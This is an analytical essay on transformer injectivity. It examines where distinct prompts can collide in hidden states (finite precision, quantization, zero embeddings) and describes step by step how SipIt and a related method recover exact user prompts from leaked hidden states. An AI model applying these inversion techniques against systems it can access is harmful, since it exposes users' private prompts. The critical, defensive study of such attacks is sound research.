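The searches did not cover some collisions in real models. Qwen models use rotary position encoding, and their tokenizers normally add no start token, so they have the forced collision between "a" and "a a". Von Strauss couldn't have found it because he only compared prompts of equal length.

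Another example comes from Meta's original Llama 3 8B, the predecessor of the Llama-3.1-8B that Nikolaou and colleagues searched. According to the model card *Llama 3 8B fixed special embedding*, the base model has all-zero weights for three special tokens, which mark the end of a turn and the start and end of a header. Prompts that differ only in which of these tokens they use therefore collide at every layer. Nikolaou and colleagues expected this kind of collision, caused by equal embeddings, only if an adversary deliberately created it.

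It isn't clear how these weights became zero. *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024) points out that weight decay pushes the input embeddings of rarely trained tokens towards zero, although in exact arithmetic they would never reach it. The theorem still holds, because under its assumptions the probability that two embeddings are exactly equal is zero. But a released model did have collisions, and tests on natural prompts would be unlikely to find them.

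Natural prompts are also a poor guide to how close two distinct states can get. *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (2026) gives a bound for two prompts that begin with the same text, then have different continuations of equal length that end in the same token. The distance between the model's outputs is at most a constant times the length of the continuation divided by the length of the shared beginning. Putting enough identical text in front of "The cat sat" and "The dog sat" would make the two outputs as close as we like, provided the context length allows it. Texts drawn at random from a dataset rarely form such pairs, which may be why the smallest distances levelled off as prompts got longer instead of shrinking.

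Nikolaou and colleagues can reply that their claim rests on the proof, which covers every pair of prompts within the context length, including those that nobody will ever sample. The 64-bit hash must have collisions because it has fewer outputs than inputs, whereas vectors of real numbers have no such limit. On this view, the search only measures the distances between vectors, which the theorem does not specify.

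This answers the hash-function objection well for any model that satisfies the theorem's assumptions. Real models only partly satisfy them, so it's still worth searching for collisions, preferably where an assumption is most likely to fail. For example, checking the embedding table for duplicate rows would have found the collisions in Llama 3 8B without running the model.

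## Does the result hold at finite numerical precision and for long prompts?

Computers store each number in a model with a fixed number of bits, usually 16 or 32, so a hidden state can take only finitely many values. There are more possible states than short prompts. But when Llama-3.1-8B, which accepts prompts of up to 131,072 tokens, runs at 16 bits, there are more prompts of 3,900 tokens than possible last-token states. Some of these prompts must therefore share a last-token state, whatever the model's parameters are. This limit doesn't apply to the states at all positions taken together, because a longer prompt produces more of them.

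### Parameters on a finite grid

The proof over real numbers shows that collisions occur only on a null set of parameters. But a computer can represent only finitely many parameter settings, which also form a null set, so the theorem does not rule out collisions in any model run on a computer. The same problem arises in training, which is why von Strauss excludes low-precision updates.

Rounding can also make states collide over a whole range of parameter values instead of only at isolated points. In the one-parameter model with states GELU(w) and GELU(2w), exact arithmetic gives a collision only at w = 0 and at about w = −0.51. But at w = −20, the first state is about −5 × 10⁻⁸⁸ and the second is even closer to zero. The smallest positive 32-bit floating-point number is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer stores both states as 0 at this and every lower w. A w drawn from a standard Gaussian will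 practically never be that low, but the probability of a collision is no longer exactly zero.

A network can still be injective at finite precision. *On the Expressive Power of Floating-Point Transformers* (2026) includes proofs that some floating-point networks map every input to a different output. But the weights in those proofs are chosen to make the networks injective, so the proofs don't guarantee that networks with trained weights are injective too.

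### More prompts than states

A last-token state in GPT-2 Small has 768 entries of 32 bits each, or 24,576 bits. Identifying one of 50,257 tokens takes log₂ 50,257 ≈ 15.6 bits. A full prompt of 1,024 tokens therefore takes about 15,990 bits, so there are enough states for every prompt to have its own.

Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 entries per state. In bf16, the 16-bit format that von Strauss used, that makes 65,536 bits. Its vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens takes 17 bits per token, so the prompts outnumber the states beyond about 3,860 tokens. The same division gives the limit for other formats:

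| Model | Bits per entry | Bits per state | Collisions certain beyond |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 32 | 24,576 | 1,570 tokens (context length 1,024) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 131,072 | 7,720 tokens |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16 | 65,536 | 3,860 tokens |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8 | 32,768 | 1,930 tokens |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 | 16,384 | 970 tokens |

These limits are generous because they assume that the model uses every bit pattern. Most bf16 patterns represent extremely large or small numbers. If every entry had an absolute value between 0.001 and 100, each would carry only about 12 bits, and collisions would be certain beyond about 2,900 tokens.

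Prompts can also collide when there are enough states for all of them, as in the first row of the table. Full-length prompts in GPT-2 Small form about 2^31,983 pairs. If their states were spread at random over all 2^24,576 possible values, we would expect about 2^7,407 colliding pairs, and the first collision would be likely at a prompt length of about 790 tokens. Real states aren't random, so this is only a rough guide.

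Nearly all of these prompts are strings of random tokens that nobody would write. Counting only plausible texts raises the limit but doesn't remove it. If each token of ordinary text adds about 3 bits, given the text before it, then beyond about 22,000 tokens there are more plausible texts than bf16 states of Llama-3.1-8B. A full-length prompt of random tokens takes 2.2 million bits, which is more than the last-token states of all 32 layers can hold combined.

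So the claim by Nikolaou and colleagues that practical training pipelines guarantee injectivity is too strong for the last-token state. It can't be true of Llama-3.1-8B at full context length in any of these formats. Their tests of prompt length stopped at about 500 tokens, which is too short for the counting argument to rule out injectivity.

With the states at every position, each additional token takes 17 bits to specify and adds a new 65,536-bit state. To tell apart two different prompts of equal length, we need only the state at the first position where they differ. Everything before that position is the same, so the state only has to distinguish about 128,000 possible tokens, however long the prompt is, and SipIt relies on this.

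### Prompts whose states converge

Counting shows that collisions exist, and long runs of a repeated token are a good place to look for them. In *Transformers need glasses!*, Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024) compared a sequence of n tokens with the same sequence plus one more copy of its last token. They proved that the two last-token states become arbitrarily close as n grows, and called this representational collapse.

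The proof makes two assumptions besides the repeated token: the token vectors and attention scores stay bounded, and the information about position fades to zero as the distance between two tokens grows. Suppose the value vectors have length one. Then after the first attention step, the distance between the two last positions is at most

Σ |αᵢ − α′ᵢ| + α′ₙ₊₁

where αᵢ and α′ᵢ are the attention weights in the shorter and longer prompt, and the sum runs over the n positions they share. The sum shrinks because moving the last position one step further away hardly changes the scores. The final term is the weight on the extra token, which shrinks because bounded scores spread the attention over more and more tokens. The residual stream adds the same vector in both prompts, since both end in the same token. The two states therefore enter the next layer close together, and the argument repeats.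 If the last tokens differed, the residual stream would keep the states apart.

A small example shows how this affects a rounded model. The prompt is a start token with value 1 followed by copies of a token "a" with value 0, and all attention scores are equal. With n tokens in total, the attention output at the last position is 1/n. Adding one more "a" changes it to 1/(n + 1), a difference of 1/(n(n + 1)), which is never zero.

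If the output is added to a residual stream that holds the number 1, the two sums for n = 20 are 1.05 and about 1.0476. Between 1 and 2, bf16 can represent only multiples of 1/128, so both sums round to 1.046875. With 32 bits, the gap between the sums falls below the spacing of the format at about 2,900 tokens. A real state has thousands of entries, and a collision requires all of them to merge, but each can merge through the same rounding.

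Representational collapse and injectivity are therefore compatible. Injectivity only requires the distance between representations to be positive, and here it stays positive even as it shrinks with longer prompts. In a rotary model, the start token removes the forced collision between these prompts, but the separation it provides shrinks with every repetition.

Barbero and colleagues measured the effect in Gemma 7B, an open Google model. They asked it how many ones a sequence contained and compared its final-layer states for sequences that differed by a single extra "1". At about 50 ones, the difference between the states was close to machine precision. The difference also shrank with length when random digits replaced the ones, but more slowly. In a copying task, adding a comma after every third digit kept the states well apart.

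If two such states do become identical, the model must give both prompts the same next-token probabilities, so it must miscount at least one of the sequences. But a wrong answer doesn't show that the states are identical, because a model can also fail to use a difference between them. Either problem could explain why Gemini 1.5 began to answer "one" at about 300 digits when Barbero and colleagues asked it for the last digit of a long run of ones ending in a zero.

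### How general is the collapse?

The assumption about position is doubtful for rotary encoding, which Gemma and most recent models use. Barbero and colleagues acknowledge that rotary encoding fades with distance only for particular queries and keys. To check, they passed random vectors through a single untrained layer with several position encodings and with none. The states converged at similar lengths in every case.

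However, random queries and keys spread attention widely, whereas a trained model can concentrate it. A score advantage of 9.1 captures 90% of the attention in a prompt of 1,000 tokens but only about 6% in one of 131,072. As the theorem implies, any fixed score advantage eventually fails to concentrate attention as the prompt grows, but a model with large scores can postpone this far beyond 50 tokens.

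*Continuity and Isolation Lead to Doubts or Dilemmas in Large Language Models* (2025) later proved a more general form of collapse for decoder-only transformers, without assuming a repeated token. In a transformer without a causal mask, changing one of n tokens moves the vectors at the other positions by an amount of order 1/n. The causal mask complicates this because the first tokens influence every later position and so have more effect than the last ones. The result still requires the position encoding's values to come from a compact set, but it lets the encoding affect the value vectors as well as the attention scores.

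There is less evidence from newer models. *You Do Not Fully Utilize Transformer's Representation Capacity* (2025) compared a Llama-type model with a variant in which attention can draw on several earlier layers. In the deeper layers of the Llama-type model, the vectors of similar tokens often fell into overlapping regions. This overlap makes tokens harder to tell apart, but it doesn't mean that their vectors collide. The paper claims that the variant improves the value vectors, but not that it improves the hidden states throughout the model.

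The tests of prompt length by von Strauss and by Nikolaou and colleagues found no collapse, but they compared random texts, which are not the kind of pair the theorem describes. The closest pairs that Nikolaou and colleagues found, most of which differed only by newlines at the end, nearly fit that description, but their states were still more than 1 apart.

Barbero and colleagues also studied a broader effect, over-squashing, in which the last-token state becomes insensitive to some part of the prompt. They bound this sensitivity by tracing every path along which information can travel from a token to the last position:

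sensitivity to token i ≤ C × (sum over all paths from i to the end of the product of the weights along the path)

Here C is a constant, and each weight is an attention weight, plus a contribution from the residual stream if the path stays at the same position. In a two-layer model with a five-token prompt, information from the first token can pass through any of the five positions, while information from the last token has only one path. This may be why Gemini was better at copying the first digit of a sequence than the last. The derivation is a rough guide because it treats attention weights as independent of the input and normalization as a constant. A token with a low bound has little influence, but it can still have some.

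Barbero and colleagues suggest limiting attention to a sliding window of recent tokens, as some layers of Gemma 2 do. This keeps attention from spreading too thinly, but it would create exact collisions if every layer used a window. With ten layers and a window of 100 tokens, tokens more than 990 positions back could not affect the last-token state, so any two prompts that differed only in those tokens would collide. Gemma 2 avoids this by alternating sliding-window layers with layers that attend to the whole prompt.

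### How much rounding can the states survive?

Suppose the margin of a set of prompts is m, meaning that their two closest states are m apart. If rounding moves each state by at most r, any two states remain at least m − 2r apart, so they stay distinct as long as r is less than m/2. Von Strauss proves that this limit is exact, because moving the two closest states by m/2 each, to the point halfway between them, makes them collide.

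The simplest kind of quantization rounds each entry to the nearest multiple of a step δ. No entry moves by more than δ/2, so a state with d entries moves by at most √d · δ/2. This is less than m/2 whenever

δ < m/√d

In Llama-3.1-8B, √d is 64. The smallest final-layer distance that Nikolaou and colleagues found was 0.620, so any step below about 0.0097 is safe for their prompts. In the first layer, the smallest distance was 0.001, so the step has to be below about 0.000016.

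This condition is sufficient but far from necessary, because it allows for a difference spread evenly over all the entries. If the whole difference of 0.620 were in one entry, any step below 0.620 would preserve it. Rounding usually preserves an evenly spread difference too. Suppose two states differ in each of 4,096 entries by a hundredth of a step, and the entries lie at random places relative to the rounding boundaries. Each entry has a 1% chance of rounding differently in the two states. The chance that no entry rounds differently is 0.99⁴⁰⁹⁶, about 10⁻¹⁸.

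### Rounding hidden states to 8 and 4 bits

Von Strauss tested the effect of rounding stored last-token states. He ran the models in bf16, found the largest absolute entry R in each layer across all prompts, and divided the range from −R to R into steps of 2R/(2ᵇ − 1) for b bits. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, he found no collisions at 8 bits and 1,713 colliding pairs at 4 bits, mostly in the deeper layers.

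The test used prompts of 512 tokens, well below the 970 at which possible prompts outnumber 4-bit states, so the choice of step is a likelier cause of the collisions. At 4 bits, every entry smaller than R/15 in magnitude becomes 0. If one entry somewhere in the layer reaches 150, all entries between −10 and 10 become 0, and the entries no longer lie at random places relative to the boundaries. Von Strauss notes that outliers may inflate the step, and that a separate scale for each entry of the state could reduce the damage. The collisions therefore reflect one crude 4-bit scheme and may not occur in better ones.

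He also compares the results with his condition, which for this model guarantees no collisions at 8 bits if R is below about 2m, and at 4 bits if R is below about m/8. He reports that the first inequality is consistent with the lack of collisions at 8 bits, while the second fails in the deeper layers, where the 4-bit collisions occur. But the theorem requires the smallest distance between any two states, and he uses his 1st-percentile margin, which can be much larger. With m = 0.620, the 8-bit guarantee would require every entry of every state to be below about 1.24. He also says the condition determines the bit width at which collisions begin, but it can't, because a sufficient condition only identifies steps that are certainly safe.

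The test applied the rounding after the model had finished. A system that quantizes activations while it runs would pass each rounded vector on to the next layer, where the errors could grow or partly cancel.

Ordinary rounding during the computation noticeably changes the hidden states. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) compared the hidden states of TinyLlama-1.1B in bf16 and in fp16, a 16-bit format that rounds eight times more finely. For the same input, the distance between the two sets of hidden states grew roughly in proportion to depth, from 0.002 at the start to 0.92 after the last of 22 layers.

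These differences are about as large as the smallest distances between different prompts in Llama-3.1-8B, which are 0.001 in the first layer and 0.620 in the last. The comparison is loose because the two models have different scales, but it suggests that someone who computes a state in one format and looks for a match among states computed in another could confuse two nearly identical prompts. It doesn't show that prompts collide within one format, because two states can both have large errors and still differ.

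### Rounding the weights

Nikolaou and colleagues quantized the weights instead of the states. Rounding the weights produces a model with slightly different parameters, which still computes its states at the usual precision. A bf16 state in Llama-3.1-8B has 65,536 bits even if each weight has only 4. Rounding the states, in contrast, reduces the number of values they can take.

They found no collisions with 8-bit integer weights (INT8) or 4-bit floating-point weights (FP4). The smallest final-layer distances were:

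| Model | 32-bit weights | INT8 | FP4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.274 | 6.597 | 2.281 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.136 | 2.692 | 1.748 |
| Phi-4-mini | 8.780 | 20.956 | 18.368 |

They conclude that quantization more than doubles the smallest distance. This is true of all three models at INT8, but at FP4 it is true only of Phi-4-mini, where the distance grows by a factor of 2.1. The factors for the other two models are 1.8 and 1.5. If the baseline is instead the smallest distance from their main search, the distance at FP4 more than triples for Llama-3.1-8B but grows by only 37% for Mistral-7B.

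Quantization might simply have made the state vectors longer, which would increase the distances between them, but the paper doesn't report their lengths. It would be odd if rounding the weights made prompts easier to distinguish, and odder still if the finer INT8 rounding did so more than FP4. The test does show that weight quantization didn't make any of the sampled prompts collide. There were also no collisions in two larger models with FP4 weights, Phi-4 (14 billion parameters) and Llama-3.1-70B, whose smallest final-layer distances were 8.759 and 3.975.

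The theorem doesn't cover these models, because each weight can take only 16 values and so its distribution has no density. Quantizing the embedding table as well can create collisions directly, because two tokens whose embeddings round to the same values are interchangeable in every prompt.

### Tokens with identical embeddings

Some released models have tokens with identical embeddings even without quantization. The clearest case is the original Llama 3 8B, for which *Llama 3 8B fixed special embedding* lists three special tokens with all-zero weights. A prompt with these tokens in ten positions has the same activations at every layer as 3¹⁰ − 1 = 59,048 other prompts, whatever its length.

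The model that Nikolaou and colleagues searched may have the same problem. Featherless AI's model page *telos agent llama 3.1 8b init* describes the reserved tokens of the Llama-3.1-8B base model as also having all-zero embeddings. This is weak evidence because it is a third party's description of a modified copy, but anyone with the weights can check it. The description is plausible because reserved tokens don't occur in ordinary text, so their input embeddings would stay untrained even after the 15 trillion training tokens reported in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024).

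Untrained tokens are common. *Fishing for Magikarp* tested the 2% of the vocabulary that looked most under-trained in many models and confirmed 556 severely under-trained tokens in Llama 3 8B, 2,450 in Qwen1.5 32B and 3,161 in Gemma 2B. The test was whether a model could be made to repeat the token, so most of these tokens may still have different embeddings. How training changes their embeddings depends on the code. OLMo v1.7 applies weight decay to all embeddings, and those of its untrained tokens are close to zero. GPT-NeoX and Pythia apply it only to weights that the current batch uses, so an unused embedding stays near its random starting value. Models that share one matrix between input and output, such as Gemma, update every row at every step.

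Weight decay alone probably doesn't produce exact zeros. With a learning rate of 0.0003 and a decay of 0.1, each step multiplies the embedding weights of an unused token by 0.99997. After a million steps, a weight of 0.02 shrinks to about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵, which both bf16 and 32-bit numbers can represent. But fp16 has a narrower range and rounds anything below about 3 × 10⁻⁸ to zero. Converting such a model to fp16, as users often do to run it on older hardware, would give the unused tokens the same embedding and create collisions that the original model didn't have.

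These collisions affect few users, because software splits up or removes many special tokens when they are entered as ordinary text, so a program has to insert them by number. But the theorem covers prompts that contain them. Nikolaou and colleagues' exhaustive test on GPT-2 Small and Gemma-3-1B was unlikely to find such a collision, because both models use the same embedding matrix for input and output. Llama-3.1-8B has a separate input table, and appending every token to a single prompt would reveal any identical rows in it.

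## How does SipIt recover the exact prompt from hidden states?

SipIt (Sequential Inverse Prompt via ITerative updates) recovers a prompt from the hidden states of one layer. It finds the first token, uses it to find the second, and continues in this way to the end of the prompt. Nikolaou and colleagues proved that SipIt returns the exact prompt with probability one under the assumptions of their injectivity theorem, and in their experiments it recovered every token correctly.

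To run SipIt, a person needs a layer's hidden state at every position, the model's weights up to that layer, and knowledge of which layer it is. Nikolaou and colleagues suggest that an attacker might get the hidden states from a system that splits a model's computation between machines, or from an API that returns them. SipIt doesn't use the model's answer or require training a second model to do the inversion.

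### One position at a time

Attention is causal, so the first state depends only on the first token. We can therefore run the model on one-token prompts until one produces the observed state. Once we know the first token, the second state depends on only one unknown token, which we can find the same way.

At each position, SipIt does the following:

1. It takes the tokens recovered so far, called the prefix.
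2. It proposes a token that it hasn't yet tried at this position.
3. It runs the model, up to the chosen layer, on the prefix followed by that token.
4. It measures the distance between the new state at this position and the observed one.
5. If the distance is within a tolerance ε, it adds the token to the prefix and moves to the next position. Otherwise it returns to step 2.

Suppose that the vocabulary is a, b and c, that each state has two entries, and that the prompt is "b a b". With invented numbers, the states might be:

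| Position | Prefix | State for a | State for b | State for c | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | (1.0, 0.2) | (0.3, 0.9) | (−0.6, 0.4) | (0.3, 0.9) |
| 2 | b | (0.8, 0.5) | (0.1, 1.1) | (−0.2, 0.1) | (0.8, 0.5) |
| 3 | b a | (1.1, 0.6) | (0.4, 0.7) | (−0.3, 0.5) | (0.4, 0.7) |

If SipIt tries the tokens in alphabetical order, it first runs the model on "a" and gets a state 0.99 away from the observed one. It rejects "a" and tries "b", whose state matches. At position 2 it tries "b a", which also matches. At position 3 it rejects "b a a" and accepts "b a b", having run the model five times in total.

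The token b gives (0.3, 0.9) at position 1 and (0.4, 0.7) at position 3, because attention mixes the earlier tokens into the later state. So SipIt can't use a fixed table with one state per token. It can compute each row only after it has found all the tokens in that row's prefix.

With a vocabulary of three tokens, there are 27 possible three-token prompts, but SipIt needs at most nine runs, three for each position. In general, SipIt replaces one search over |V|^T prompts with T searches over |V| tokens, where |V| is the vocabulary size and T is the prompt length. For 20 tokens in GPT-2, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible prompts, but SipIt needs at most about a million runs.

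*Injective and Invertible LLMs*, Mencattini and Nikolaou's slides on the paper, lists the two assumptions behind this saving: causal attention and access to the layer's full matrix of states. Without a causal mask, every state would depend on every token, so SipIt could not start by recovering the first token alone.

### Which token to try next

The simplest way to choose candidates is to go through the vocabulary in random order. In GPT-2 this takes about 25,000 tries per position on average. Nikolaou and colleagues use this version, which they call BruteForce, only as a baseline.

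Their main version uses the gradient to guess which tokens are worth trying. It replaces the unknown token's embedding with a vector e that it can adjust freely. The model processes the prefix followed by e and produces a state F(e), and the error is

½ ‖F(e) − ĥ‖²

where ĥ is the observed state. The gradient of this error with respect to e gives the direction in which to move e so that F(e) gets closer to ĥ. After each small move, SipIt proposes the untried token whose embedding is nearest to e, and runs the model on that real token to check it. If the token doesn't match, SipIt moves e again.

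As an example, suppose the embeddings are single numbers, 0.1 for a, 0.9 for b and −0.5 for c, and the model doubles them, so F(e) = 2e. The observed state is 1.8, so the correct token is b. At e = 0 the gradient is 2(2e − 1.8) = −3.6, and with a step size of 0.1, e moves to 0.36. The nearest embedding belongs to a, whose state of 0.2 doesn't match. The next step moves e to 0.576, which is nearest to b, and b's state of 1.8 matches, so SipIt finds the token without trying c.

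In a real model F isn't linear, and e can settle in the wrong place. SipIt still reaches the right token eventually, because it never proposes the same token twice at a position. The gradient affects only the order in which it tries tokens. To speed up the search, Nikolaou and colleagues also cap the length of the gradient at 1 and move e onto the nearest untried embedding after every 50 proposals.

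### The correctness theorem and "linear time"

By the correctness theorem, SipIt recovers the prompt with probability one after at most T·|V| checks, provided that the observed states are exact and the model satisfies the assumptions of the injectivity theorem.

The proof treats the layers up to the chosen one as a complete, shorter transformer. The candidates at each position share the same prefix and differ only in their last token. The injectivity theorem implies that their hidden states almost surely differ, so exactly one candidate matches the observed state. SipIt finds it by trying every token if necessary, and the same argument then applies at the next position because the prefix is correct.

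SipIt only requires its candidates to have different last-token states, which is a much weaker condition than the full injectivity theorem. The candidates always end in different tokens, which is the easy case in the theorem's proof. The exhaustive search on GPT-2 Small and Gemma-3-1B tested this condition for ten prompts.

Nikolaou and colleagues describe SipIt as linear-time, but the theorem bounds the number of checks, not the running time. Recovering 20 GPT-2 tokens takes at most 20 × 50,257 = 1,005,140 checks, each of which runs the model up to the chosen layer. As they note, the running time is linear only if the time per check stays bounded.

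Each check takes more computation when the prefix is longer. If SipIt reprocessed the whole prefix for each candidate, a 100-token prompt would require about 24 times as much computation as a 20-token prompt in the worst case, instead of five times. Storing the prefix's keys and values avoids most of the extra computation, since the model then processes only one new position per candidate.

### Noise and the choice of tolerance

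An observed state may differ slightly from the one that SipIt computes, for instance because a different machine produced it. By the robustness theorem, SipIt still recovers the prompt if this difference is less than half the local gap at every position. The local gap is the smallest distance between the states of any two candidates at a position.

In the last row of the table, the closest candidates are a and b, 0.71 apart, so SipIt can tolerate noise of up to about 0.35. Suppose noise changes the observed state from (0.4, 0.7) to (0.5, 0.8). The noisy state is 0.14 from the state for b and 0.63 from the state for a. With a tolerance of 0.2, SipIt accepts only b. With 0.1 it would reject every token, and with 0.7 it would accept a if it tried a first. The wrong token would then become part of the prefix, so the states computed at later positions would also be wrong.

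The algorithm as printed has no instruction for a position where no token matches, so it would go on to the next position with a prefix one token too short. In the appendix, Nikolaou and colleagues suggest starting with a small tolerance and raising it only if nothing matches, or setting it in advance using hidden states whose tokens are known.

The theorem in the main text is slightly stronger than the one proved in the appendix. The main text only requires the noise at each position to be less than half the gap at that position. The appendix requires a single tolerance that is at least as large as the noise at every position and smaller than half of every gap.

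The difference can lead SipIt to accept the wrong token. In the table, half the gap is 0.49 at position 1 and 0.35 at position 3. Suppose noise shifts the first state by 0.45 and the third by 0.34 in the direction of a. Both shifts are small enough for the main text's version. But SipIt needs a tolerance of at least 0.45 to accept b at position 1, and at position 3 the state for a is then only 0.37 away, so it could wrongly accept a. One solution is to check the whole vocabulary at each position and take the nearest candidate. This requires no tolerance and is always correct when the noise is less than half the local gap.

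In another respect the theorem is stricter than necessary, because the local gap covers all pairs of candidates, including pairs unrelated to the prompt. The original Llama 3 8B has three special tokens with identical embeddings, so its local gap is zero at every position and the theorem allows no noise. In practice, recovery depends on the distance from the correct token to the nearest other candidate, so ordinary text in that model is unaffected. If a prompt contains one of the three special tokens, SipIt returns whichever of them it tries first.

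### Results on GPT-2

Nikolaou and colleagues ran all their experiments on a single NVIDIA A100 GPU. The main test used GPT-2 Small and 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, of which 90 were meaningful sentences and 10 were random token sequences.

| Method | Mean time per prompt | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SipIt | 28 s | 100% |
| BruteForce | 3,890 s | 100% |
| HardPrompts | 6,133 s | 0% |

The standard deviation of SipIt's times was 36 seconds, more than the mean, so a few prompts must have taken much longer than the rest.

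HardPrompts, which Wen and colleagues published in 2023, uses gradients to adjust all the tokens of a prompt together. It was designed to find prompts for models that combine images and text, where any prompt with the right effect is acceptable. Nikolaou and colleagues adapted it to use the same error function as SipIt and gave it about 250,000 optimization steps per prompt. Its failure suggests that gradients alone aren't enough and that the search has to go position by position, as BruteForce does without gradients. The failure is weak evidence about how well HardPrompts works for its original purpose.

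SipIt was about 139 times faster than BruteForce, which is roughly two orders of magnitude, though the paper describes the difference as "several" orders. This advantage may depend on the implementation. BruteForce needs about 500,000 checks per prompt on average, so each check took about 8 milliseconds, which suggests that it tested the candidates one by one.

However, the candidates at a position don't depend on each other, so a graphics processor can run thousands of them in parallel. GPT-2 Small needs about 170 million arithmetic operations per candidate, or 8.5 trillion for the whole vocabulary. An A100 can do that in about half a second at its peak 32-bit speed. A parallel brute-force search might therefore take around a second per token, about the same as SipIt's 1.4 seconds. It would also find the nearest candidate, so it wouldn't need a tolerance.

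A second test used 150 prompts of 100 tokens each, 50 from each of three sources, and SipIt again recovered all of them exactly. The mean time per prompt was 146 seconds for text from GPT-2's training data, 129 seconds for Wikipedia and 107 seconds for random tokens. That is 1.1 to 1.5 seconds per token, about the same as for the 20-token prompts, so the time did grow roughly linearly with prompt length over this range.

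Nikolaou and colleagues suggest that random sequences are faster to invert because their hidden states are more spread out, which gives the search a clearer direction. With 50 prompts per group and such variable times, the difference in speed between random tokens and training text is probably real, but the one between random tokens and Wikipedia could be due to chance.

They also timed SipIt at each of GPT-2 Small's 12 layers, on prompts of 20 to 200 tokens. The time rose only slightly with depth, even though checking a candidate at the last layer means running 12 layers instead of one. They think this is probably because the search needs fewer steps in deeper layers. But they don't report how many candidates SipIt tried at each layer, so work that takes the same time at every layer could also explain the result. For example, SipIt has to rank all 50,257 embeddings each time it moves e,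 whichever layer the states come from.

### Results on larger models

Nikolaou and colleagues also tested SipIt on larger models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with 4-bit weights (FP4), using 50 prompts of 10 tokens. SipIt recovered every prompt, taking an average of 112 seconds for Mistral and 549 seconds for Llama. At each position it tried about 60 tokens in Mistral (0.19% of the vocabulary) and 270 in Llama (0.21%). Zero failures in 50 prompts is still consistent with a failure rate of up to about 6% per prompt.

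In another test, they used sentences that both models split into the same tokens, and inversion took 73 and 345 seconds. SipIt again tried about 0.2% of the vocabulary in both models, and they conclude that inversion time grows linearly with vocabulary size. Two models that also differ in other ways are weak evidence for a linear law. But the result suggests that vocabulary size still matters when SipIt uses the gradient, since Llama's vocabulary is four times as large and SipIt tried about four times as many tokens.

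Nikolaou and colleagues present the FP4 experiment as evidence that SipIt tolerates noise, but this depends on which model checked the candidates. If the 4-bit model both produced the observed states and checked the candidates, there was no noise to tolerate, because SipIt compared the model's states with states from the same model. A test of the robustness theorem would need states from the 4-bit model and checks by the original, or the reverse. They describe the results as performance "on FP4-quantized models", which suggests that they used the same model for both.

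### What the experiments leave open

The longest prompts in these tests were 200 tokens, in GPT-2 Small. In the larger models, SipIt recovered only 10 tokens per prompt. At the speed measured for Llama-3.1-8B, about 55 seconds per token, a 1,000-token prompt would take around 15 hours, even if each check took no longer as the prompt grew. An error also matters more in a long prompt because every later position depends on it. Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, ran the released code and also got every prompt right, but they used 10-token prompts in GPT-2 Small.

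None of the reported tests recovered a prompt from states computed on a different kind of hardware. Processors can add the same numbers in a different order and get slightly different sums. These differences are unlikely to prevent recovery in GPT-2 Small at 32 bits. The closest of 1,000 continuations of a prompt had states more than 1 apart on average. The gap over the full vocabulary may be smaller, but rounding errors at 32 bits are normally far below 1.

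Larger models usually run at 16 bits, where the errors are much bigger, as the comparison of two formats in TinyLlama showed. Whether SipIt would work despite such errors depends on the model's local gaps. Nikolaou and colleagues leave recovery under noise to future work.

SipIt would also fail to find an exact match if the person running it had slightly different weights than the model that produced the states, for example the public version of a model that a company has since fine-tuned. In *LLM-Attack Suite*, Politis and Pappas (2026) measured the effect of this mismatch using a different algorithm. They fine-tuned ten copies of GPT-2 and reconstructed 32-token passages from the states after the sixth layer, considering only 32 candidates per position and keeping the two best partial reconstructions.

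They recovered 94.8% of tokens and 20.2% of complete passages with the fine-tuned weights, and 94.2% of tokens and 13.7% of passages with the public weights. Using the wrong weights therefore barely reduced token recovery in this test, although fine-tuning on 128 short documents may not change a model very much. If 5% of tokens are wrong, few 32-token passages are recovered without an error, so the low share of complete passages also shows what SipIt gains by being able to try the whole vocabulary.

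SipIt also can't handle missing positions. If one state in the middle of the prompt is missing, SipIt can't check the token there, so it would have to try every pair of tokens for that position and the next, and compare the results with the next observed state. In GPT-2 that means up to 2.5 billion pairs. The comparison would also be more delicate, because the first token of each pair affects the next state only through attention.

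Each additional consecutive missing state multiplies the number of combinations by the vocabulary size. If the missing states are at the end of the prompt, the tokens there can't be recovered, because no earlier state depends on them. If only the last state is available, the search again covers |V|^T prompts. Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient algorithm for this case to future work.

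## How do other exact recovery methods work, and where do they fail?

*Hidden No More* (Thomas, Zahran and colleagues) presented a search similar to SipIt in July 2025, three months before Nikolaou and colleagues published SipIt. Both methods recover a prompt from hidden states token by token and need the model's weights and a layer's per-position states, but they choose which token to try next differently. Two other methods adjust continuous vectors by gradient descent and turn them into tokens only at the end, which leads to more mistakes.

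### Guessing the next token

SipIt uses gradients to decide which tokens are worth trying. Thomas and colleagues use a language model's guesses instead. After "The cat sat on the", for example, "mat" and "floor" would be near the top of the list. They give the full algorithm in *An Attack to Break Permutation-Based Private Third-Party Inference Schemes for LLMs* (2025). At each position, it does the following:

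1. A language model reads the tokens recovered so far and ranks the whole vocabulary by how likely each token is to come next.
2. The algorithm runs the attacked model on the prefix plus the top-ranked token, up to the chosen layer.
3. It adds up the absolute differences between the entries of the new state and those of the observed one. This sum is the L1 distance.
4. If the distance is below a threshold ε, it accepts the token. Otherwise it tries the next token in the ranking.
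5. If no token in the vocabulary passes, it takes the one with the smallest distance.

In the experiments, the attacked model also did the ranking. Thomas and colleagues tested instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B on 1,000 web texts of up to 50 tokens, using states from layers 1, 6, 11, 16, 21 and 26. They recovered every text exactly at all six layers of Gemma. In Llama, they recovered every text exactly at the first four of these layers but missed one at layer 21 and three at layer 26. Smaller tests with prompts of more than 200 tokens gave similar results.

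The ranking cut the search to about 100 candidates per position, and a 50-token text took around two minutes. Thomas and colleagues report a speedup of more than 1,000 times over trying tokens in an arbitrary order. This holds for Gemma, where an arbitrary order would take 128,000 tries on average for a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens, but the speedup for Llama is only about 640 times. Storing the prefix's keys and values made the search a further 20 times faster, approximately.

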